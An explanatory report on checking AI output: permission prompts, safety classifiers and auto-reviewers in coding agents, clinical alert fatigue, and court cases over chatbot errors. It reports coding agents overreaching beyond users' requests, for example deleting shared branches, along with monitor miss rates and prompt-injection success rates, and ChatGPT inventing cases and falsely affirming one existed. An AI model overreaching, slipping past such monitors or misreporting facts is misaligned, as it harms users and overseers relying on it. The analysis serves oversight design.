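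Rubber Duck, an experimental reviewer in GitHub's Copilot coding tool, runs when Copilot decides that a stage warrants a second opinion, such as after planning or a complex change (GitHub, 2026). GPT-5.4 then reviews a Claude model's work. Users can also ask for a review. Selective checking lowers the average load, but *Think Again or Think Longer?*, a 2026 paper on budgeting for second checks, warns that the slowest answers may still get slower, because each checked answer has to wait for a second model call.

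The delay from checking every answer is a strong objection for chatbot replies, but a weak one for research reports and code, where people already expect to wait. Microsoft and Anthropic introduced their reviewers in products for those slower kinds of work.

### Readers who leave it to the machine

People may check less once they know that a machine has checked. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. Each did one session with plain quotations and one in which software compared every quotation with its source and underlined close matches in green, partial ones in yellow and poor ones in red. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 were yellow or red, and 79 of those were wrong. That is a far better hit rate than most of the checkers in the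 table above achieved, probably because matching words is much easier than judging whether a claim is true.

The colours directed attention well. People who hovered over both kinds of underline hovered 3.2 times over each low-confidence quotation and 0.9 times over each green one.

The evidence that people checked more overall is weaker. Hovers rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person, which Xu and colleagues call a substantial increase in verification, but about 95% of the hovers in the colour session were on the underlines, which the other session didn't have. Hovers over the ordinary citation numbers fell from 3.5 to about 1.2 per person, and the number of times people opened a source did not clearly change. Trust in the assistant rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7.

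Paying less attention to green quotations is sensible if they are right. Xu and colleagues reviewed only the yellow and red ones, so we can't tell from their study how many errors the green ones contained or whether people missed more errors. Irons's experiment, in which readers accepted most of the wrong answers that a second AI defended, is more worrying, but that AI was not looking for faults.

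How much complacency matters depends on how carefully people checked before. Let u be the share of errors that a reader catches without help, m the share that the machine removes first, and v the share of the remaining errors that the reader still catches. The machine makes things worse only if

(1 − m) × (1 − v) > 1 − u

If an automatic checker removes 40% of errors, about the share that the heart-guideline checker caught, a casual reader who used to catch 10% can stop checking and still be better off, because 60% of errors get through instead of 90%. A lawyer who looks up every citation and catches 95% of errors would let through 12 times as many if they stopped checking. Even if the checker removed 80%, the lawyer would have to catch three-quarters of the remaining errors to do as well as before.

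## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has seen it. Many agents therefore show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The system starts this check and the user carries it out, so it happens even when nobody suspects an error. But an agent can ask so often that users stop reading the prompts.

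### One yes or no per action

Before Anthropic introduced auto mode, its coding agent Claude Code asked by default for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user could allow the action, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five products from Anthropic and OpenAI, found a strong trend towards frequent prompts.

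To judge a prompt, the user has to know what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands, not their effects. A request to run a script, for example, may give the script's name but not its contents. File edits are easier to assess because they often come with a before-and-after view, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

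Users approve nearly all permission prompts in coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

Many users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started without them, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). Too many needless prompts can therefore let harmful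 actions go unchecked, because people turn the prompts off.

### A classifier takes over the approvals

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, a classifier handles most approvals. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August.

Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder run without review. The user can inspect and undo the edits with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files). Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if it flagged the action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

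In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier blocks this, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

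Anthropic measured needless stops on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. It measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| Measure | Quick decision alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
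| Artificial data leaks let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the needless stops but more than doubles the number of dangerous actions that get through. If, for illustration, one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the slower stage would avoid about 780 needless stops for each extra dangerous action it let through. That is worthwhile if the dangerous action deletes an hour's work, but not if it deletes a company's customer records.

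The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

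*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found much higher error rates. It used 128 software maintenance requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped and stopped 19.8% of those it should have allowed, according to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The researchers made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so 81% is not its miss rate in everyday use. But people do give agents vague instructions, and Anthropic's own account of its misses suggests that the classifier is weakest when the user's consent is vague.

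### OpenAI's Codex asks at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for permission mainly when an action would go outside its sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit the project's files and run local commands without approval. For instance, it needs permission to use the network or change files elsewhere. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which Anthropic says cuts permission prompts by 84%.

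In April 2026 OpenAI added a second agent that can answer these requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A user approving by hand would have faced prompts for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and asked the user about the other three.

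The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overreached. Auto mode caught 83%, but Anthropic tested it on real cases, which may be subtler. OpenAI reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This measure of needless stops treats the users' approvals as correct, which is a weak standard if people approve almost everything. Trębacz and colleagues say they built the reviewer partly because some users approve commands without fully understanding them.

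Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. The difference reflects the models more than the reviewers. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reviewer therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop.

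Neither design reviews every action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer does not check actions already allowed inside the sandbox, so it would miss a harmful change to the project's own files.

### What a 97% approval rate proves

Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking through by reflex, but the rate alone can't show that. If one prompt in 1,000 proposes something harmful, a user who catches every harmful action and one who catches none will have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. OpenAI's reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of the requests it received, so a careful person could plausibly approve 97%.

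Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they do not approve every request. But users can reject a harmless plan because they want the job done differently, while they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

Anthropic gathered better evidence in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

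This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands among routine ones. The size of the effect is less certain, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some of the decline over a session may also have occurred because people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic's figures from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if the systems flagged auto-mode sessions two or three times as often, the rate of harm across all sessions could be the same in both modes.

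People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the overreach, roughly as much as an automatic reviewer did (about 54%). They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they faced far fewer prompts, or because more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal.

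A third group in the same experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Their prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but having fewer prompts did not make them more careful. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

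Inattention and harmless prompts can both contribute to the approval rate, since a long run of harmless prompts gives users a good reason to stop reading them. Nobody has published how much of the approval rate each accounts for in coding agents. To find out, reviewers who know the project could take a random sample of real prompts and judge whether each action should have gone ahead, without seeing the user's decision. That would give the share of prompts that were harmful and the share of harmful ones that users approved. Because harmful actions are rare, the sample would need extra risky-looking cases, and the results would need to be corrected for them. Planting harmless test prompts at random moments in people's work would then show how attention changes over a session.

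Why users approve requests matters for products that learn from past approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat them as a stable preference. A tool that did could base later permissions on a tired user's habit.

### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

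Hospitals have made this kind of measurement. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software can warn that the drug may interact with another one the patient takes, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% CI 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, so a high override rate is a very poor measure of how many warnings people wrongly ignored.

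Nearly all the overrides of drug interaction alerts at a Belgian hospital seem to have been justified. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examined 38,409 alerts about interactions the hospital classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8% of those.

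The software was at fault in many cases. It raised an alert whenever a patient had orders for two interacting drugs within seven days of each other, even if one had replaced the other. Half of the alerts were about two blood thinners, and the patient was still getting both in only 1.1% of the overrides reviewed for that group. It would therefore have been mostly wrong to conclude from the 88.2% that doctors were careless. But the pharmacists recommended a change in 453 cases, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. Scrapping the alerts because of the 96.8% would have meant losing those recommendations.

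Cutting the number of alerts helps less than one might expect. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The share of drug orders that raised any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Doctors and nurses were no more likely to accept warnings about duplicate drugs, and slightly less likely to accept warnings about allergies.

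Even the small rise may not reflect better attention, because removing the alerts people ignore most raises the average acceptance rate by itself. Among orders with a single alert, the number of interaction alerts staff accepted fell from 398 to 175. Some alerts the hospital removed had evidently been leading staff to change prescriptions, though the study didn't assess whether those changes helped patients.

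Choosing alerts for a particular setting has worked better. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. When the software showed only alerts that mattered in intensive care, high-risk drug combinations fell by 12% (95% CI 5% to 18%). Four of the units had not used such alerts before, so part of the benefit may come from having alerts at all.

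Ranking alerts by severity also seems to help. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same checking service. Staff followed 29% of alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the one that didn't. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders outright, so the 100% doesn't show that staff paid more attention. The gap for moderately severe alerts, again 29% against 10%, is more informative, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

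Permission prompts in coding agents should be judged by how much damage reaches users, not by how many prompts users refuse, because warnings can change decisions without clearly reducing harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies and found that alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not clearly reduce harmful interactions or deaths.

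### Ask by cost and reversibility

The first section's rule can help decide which actions deserve a prompt, but d, the chance that the check catches the error, now depends on how often the product prompts the user. Suppose that a prompt takes 10 seconds to read and one action in 1,000 is harmful. If the user catches 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, a prompt is worthwhile only when the harm would set the user back more than about 16 hours of work. If the user catches 5%, that threshold rises to about 56 hours. Every needless prompt therefore wastes 10 seconds and makes the user less likely to catch a harmful action at the next prompt.

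Undoing a bad edit takes minutes when version control has kept the old file, so asking about edits like that is almost never worth it. Losing a production database can cost far more than 56 hours. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The product blocks the worst, allows the low-risk ones and asks a person about the remainder. Applied to some typical actions, that might give:

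| Action | If it goes wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project's files | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Edit a file under version control | Restore the old version | Allow, and show the change afterwards |
| Delete branches on a shared server | Colleagues may lose work | Ask, and list the branches |
| Alter a production database | The loss may be permanent | Ask every time |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing. Its agents read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. They also always ask before submitting a job to run, so a user who turns off confirmation for routine commands out of irritation still gets this more important prompt.

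Even when prompts are rare, users need to be able to understand them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse the action, and let the user specify whether they are refusing one command or ruling out a whole approach. Such a prompt would still interrupt everyone who sees it, as the forced pauses in Buçinca's experiment did, but it would give them something specific to judge.

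Sorting actions well is difficult, and a file's folder is only a rough guide to whether someone can undo a change to it. The counts from the independent test of auto mode imply that 51 of the 142 actions it should have stopped never reached the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes much of the problem to unmonitored file edits. An edit to a settings file is easy to reverse while it is only in the project, but not necessarily after a live service has started using it. A product that allows such edits without a prompt could ask when the change takes effect.

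## Who answers for an unchecked error: courts and regulators

When a user approves an action and the agent then deletes the wrong database, the company that built the agent can point out that the user said yes. Courts mostly decide whether the user should bear the loss, because a case reaches them after the error has happened and somebody has to pay. That is a separate question from whether the approval prompt was likely to prevent the error, and the two can have different answers. Punishing the right person may lead others to check more carefully, but it may also change very little.

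### A lawyer's duty to check

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against the airline, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted a filing that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, imposed a $5,000 penalty. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that existing rules make lawyers the gatekeepers of what they file. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis, so a lawyer who uses AI for those arguments is in effect required to check them.

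The two lawyers failed in different ways. Peter LoDuca reviewed the filing for flow and grammar, then signed it without reading any of the cases it cited. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, looked up one of the cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. (The order leaves open whether he did this before the first filing or only before a later one.) He guessed that the case was unpublished or hard to get, because it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent one. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case did "indeed exist". The lookup gave the right result, but a check catches an error only if the person running it is prepared to believe the result, and Schwartz explained it away.

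*Mata* punished the lawyers only partly for not checking, though it is often cited for that. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he could impose sanctions only for bad faith, and sloppy research alone would not have been enough. He found bad faith in LoDuca's signing without any inquiry. But much of the order concerns what the lawyers did after Avianca reported that it couldn't find the cases, and Castel wrote that things would have looked different if they had come clean then. Later courts have reasoned similarly. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and said a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have paid less. Lower penalties for candor are a sensible way to encourage honesty, but they weaken the penalty for skipping the check.

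### Whether the penalties worked

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the people involved were representing themselves, but lawyers appear often too. Vaquill AI counted 4 American entries involving a lawyer from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October.

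So a known duty, backed by fines and embarrassing publicity, did not stop the errors. It may still have lowered the error rate, which can't be calculated from the list because the list doesn't give the total number of filings involving AI. If that total grows quickly, the number of bad filings can rise while the rate falls. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The list is also incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and that most state trial court decisions are hard to find.

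The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this decline will disappear as more decisions from recent quarters turn up. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. A real decline still seems likely, and because AI use is rising, the number of cases relative to use has probably fallen faster than the count.

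Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. The timing fits, since courts were already imposing penalties throughout the steep rise of 2025. The direct evidence on models is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. The share of citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. But UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, of models up to late 2026. Academic references aren't court citations, but the newer models may well have improved on both.

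Fewer invented cases don't necessarily mean fewer errors. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A judge can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but a needless concession takes much longer to notice and would never appear in Charlotin's list.

### Why a duty leaves gaps

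Fines alone may not give lawyers enough reason to check their citations. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes five minutes to look up, checking them all costs $500 at $300 an hour. Vaquill AI puts the median penalty at $3,000 among cases in which American lawyers received a monetary penalty. A lawyer who cared only about money would therefore check only if the chance of getting caught with a fake citation exceeded one in six. Most lawyers would check at lower odds, because they also have a reputation to protect and clients they don't want to harm. But cutting the time for each lookup from five minutes to almost nothing would encourage more checking than doubling the fine.

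Some lawyers also do their checking before the AI's last edit, which leaves the text they file unverified. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. According to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026), lawyers at a Maryland firm said that they had researched their cases in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and that an AI editing tool then introduced errors.

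Lawyers still need to check the output of tools made for legal work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents produced false material 17% to 33% of the time.

The duty to check is hardest to meet for people without a lawyer. Liu and colleagues note that many of them don't know AI can invent a case and can't afford the databases that would reveal it. When they don't check, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. Fining a lawyer who knew better may be fair, but fining an unrepresented tenant doesn't give them access to a database like Westlaw.

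### Certificates, pop-ups and automatic lookups

Courts have responded mainly by restating the duty more specifically. In November 2026 the federal appeals court in Denver adopted a rule requiring everyone who files to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027 the court can strike a filing, treat an argument as waived, dismiss an appeal or impose a fine. Florida changed its rules in June so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that the authorities exist and are accurately cited. EIN Presswire's *E-Filing Portal adds AI certification reminder for court filings* describes a pop-up that reminds people of this when they file.

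The Florida pop-up shows the same warning whether a brief is honest or invented. It has two advantages over the notice under a chatbot's answer. It appears just before the person submits the text, and it reaches the person who will face the consequences of a mistake. Florida's portal handled more than 1.8 million submissions in one month, so comparing its cases with those of other states could show whether the warning helps.

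National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* argues that certificates add nothing, because Rule 11 already requires one. That is a little too strong, since a specific promise about quotations is harder to overlook than a general one about legal arguments. But the article's alternative is better. Filers would attach a copy of every case they cite, and the court's software would reject any filing that was missing a copy. When Castel demanded the decisions in *Mata*, however, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, so the article is wrong to assume that nobody can attach the text of an invented case. The software would therefore have to compare citations with a database that the filer doesn't control. Another proposal in National Law Review comes closer to this by requiring a link from every citation to an official or reputable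 database, which would force lawyers to look for the case while drafting.

Databases for checking citations already exist. Free Law Project, the American non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers software that compares all the citations in a document with more than 18 million on record and flags those it can't find. Thomson Reuters' *AI built for the bench* advertises a product for judges that automatically verifies every citation and flags overruled cases. BriefCatch (2026) launched a checker in March and offers it to federal and state courts as well as law firms. The company ran it on the brief behind the $2,500 fine and reported that it found every error the court had listed and seven more. The test covered only one brief, which the company chose, and BriefCatch didn't report how many valid citations the software flagged.

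In a larger test, Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had an AI agent built on GPT-5 search legal databases for each citation. The table combines their detection rates with Hicks's account of what each kind of mistake requires.

| Mistake | Planted errors the agent caught | What it takes to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Nearly all | A database lookup |
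| A quotation has a word or two changed | 95.2% | The text of the decision |
| The case doesn't support the point | 83.2% | A careful read |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | Official page numbers, often behind a paywall |
| A later court overturned the case | Not tested | A service that tracks later rulings |
| The argument hurts the client | Not tested | A lawyer who knows the case |

The agent caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%. This implies that about 41% of its flags were right, in a set where a quarter of the citations were bad. Ordinary briefs contain far fewer errors, so most flags would be false. A court could safely use the software to request proof that a cited case exists, but it shouldn't let the software reject a brief for misreading a case.

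Automatic checking doesn't shift responsibility for errors. The law firm Steptoe notes that the lawyer who signs a filing still has the duty to verify it, even as Thomson Reuters makes verification the selling point of its rebuilt assistant. A court can hold the lawyer fully responsible and still install a system that looks up citations when documents are filed.

### A customer who didn't check the airline's chatbot

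In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. While looking for flights, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it suggested booking first and applying for the discount later. Air Canada's staff then said the airline didn't allow this. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today.

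In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. The airline's more relevant argument here, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, was that Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer because it included a link to the page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to compare one part of its website with another, or why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

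A customer who opened the chatbot's link would have learned that Air Canada had published two conflicting policies, but not which one was true. The airline could easily have checked the answer against its own policy and been nearly certain of the result. Few people open such links, so a company that relies on them to correct its chatbot should expect most errors to get through.

The standard in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was reasonable care to keep statements accurate and not misleading (Sookman, 2024), so the ruling doesn't make companies liable for every chatbot error. A company that tested its chatbot and checked answers about refunds might meet that standard even if the chatbot still made occasional mistakes. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so its reasoning may persuade courts but does not bind them.

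In both *Moffatt* and *Mata*, the party held responsible had presented a chatbot's words as its own, the airline to a customer and the lawyers to a court. This was true even though the lawyers, as users, had to check the chatbot's answers and the airline's customer did not. Neither decision concerned the company that built the language model.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found little evidence on whether people trust a chatbot more when a company or hospital stands behind it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people acted on an answer, but far fewer directly measured whether they doubted or checked it. Few observed people using a real organisation's chatbot, and none compared risky topics with harmless ones in the same experiment. Rivers's view of what customers can fairly be expected to do is therefore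 a judgement about fairness, unsupported by any firm finding about behaviour.

### When a disclaimer counts

A disclaimer helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it wrote that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. Walters was not involved in the lawsuit, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the statement as fact. The court also found insufficient evidence of negligence and no damages that Walters could recover.

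The journalist in *Walters* was an unusually careful reader who had other material about the lawsuit, soon established that the statement was false and never published it. The case therefore did not test the disclaimer on someone who believed the answer. A defamation claim also depends on how a reader would understand the words, and a disclaimer is directly relevant to that. It is much less relevant to whether a company took care, which was the issue the tribunal considered in *Moffatt*. *Walters* does not establish that a warning protects a company whenever a user acts on a wrong answer.

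Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no clear effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, people told about the weaknesses of AI sources became more sceptical of AI in general but were just as influenced by the falsehoods they read. Bo's study is an exception, because a reminder did help people with its logic questions. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better than general warnings, and in one study they helped people spot errors in three kinds of task.

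Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the organisation that posts the disclaimer usually advertises the product too, and that its advertising can undo the doubt the disclaimer is meant to create. Regulators sometimes take action over such advertising. DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

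### A warning in place of a safer design

Product-safety law already treats disclaimers as a last resort. Engineers are supposed to remove a hazard if they reasonably can, then guard against what remains, and then warn about the rest. American courts apply a version of this principle. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, favours a reasonable safer design over a warning that would leave a significant risk in place.

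The Texas Supreme Court applied the principle in 1998, in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tyre on a slightly larger rim, and it exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed a worker thrown into the air. The court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, because competitors already used a safer construction. The mechanic's mistake was foreseeable, and a better design could have made it harmless.

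The parallel is close for invented court cases. Looking up a citation takes little effort, works nearly every time and is already possible, so a legal drafting tool that prints "verify all citations" instead of looking them up resembles the tyre with the label. The parallel is much weaker for medical claims. The checker in Masimov's heart-guideline experiment missed many errors and raised many mistaken objections, so a design like that isn't clearly safer, and a specific warning may be the best option for now. The principle also developed around physical injuries, and courts may hesitate to extend it to a lost discount or a damaged reputation.

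### What European law adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses overreliance on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. This duty is fairly weak, because an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still approve recommendations without reading them.

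Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law requires this check only for that use, presumably because a false match can get an innocent person arrested.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ordinary chatbot answers mostly fall outside Article 14 anyway.

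The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Under the directive, as in the tyre case, a warning alone can't make a defective product safe. Makers also can't exclude their liability by contract.

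The directive would not have helped most of the people in this section. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses or harm to reputation. Moffatt lost money, Walters complained of a false accusation, and Mata's lawyers paid a penalty. The directive might cover family photos wiped by a coding agent, but it would not cover a company's customer records. It also doesn't treat information as a product. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose and a patient takes it, the maker can argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong. Courts will have to decide whether that distinction makes sense for software whose purpose is to produce information. They can also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, which again raises the question of whether failing to check an answer is a fault.

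### Responsibility for users

The strongest reason to hold users responsible, given in the first section, is that they know what an answer is for. This reason applies well to professionals, who also choose the tool and have the training to check its answers, but poorly to Moffatt, because Air Canada knew why someone would ask its chatbot about bereavement fares.

A second argument, that adults should be free to take a quick, unchecked answer, is persuasive when the user alone bears the consequences. In *Mata*, others bore many of them. Castel listed the opponent's wasted time and money, the court's wasted time, the client's lost arguments and the possible harm to judges whose names ChatGPT had put on false opinions. Freedom to take risks doesn't normally include imposing them on others. Where the risk is only the user's, a check that is on by default and easy to turn off still leaves the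 user free to choose.

Some argue that people who stop checking forget how to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that AI caused the difference. The argument also depends on which check the machine takes over. Lawyers learn little from typing a citation into a database to see whether the case exists. The skill they need to keep is deciding whether the case supports their argument, which the machine also does less reliably.

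### Responsibility for providers

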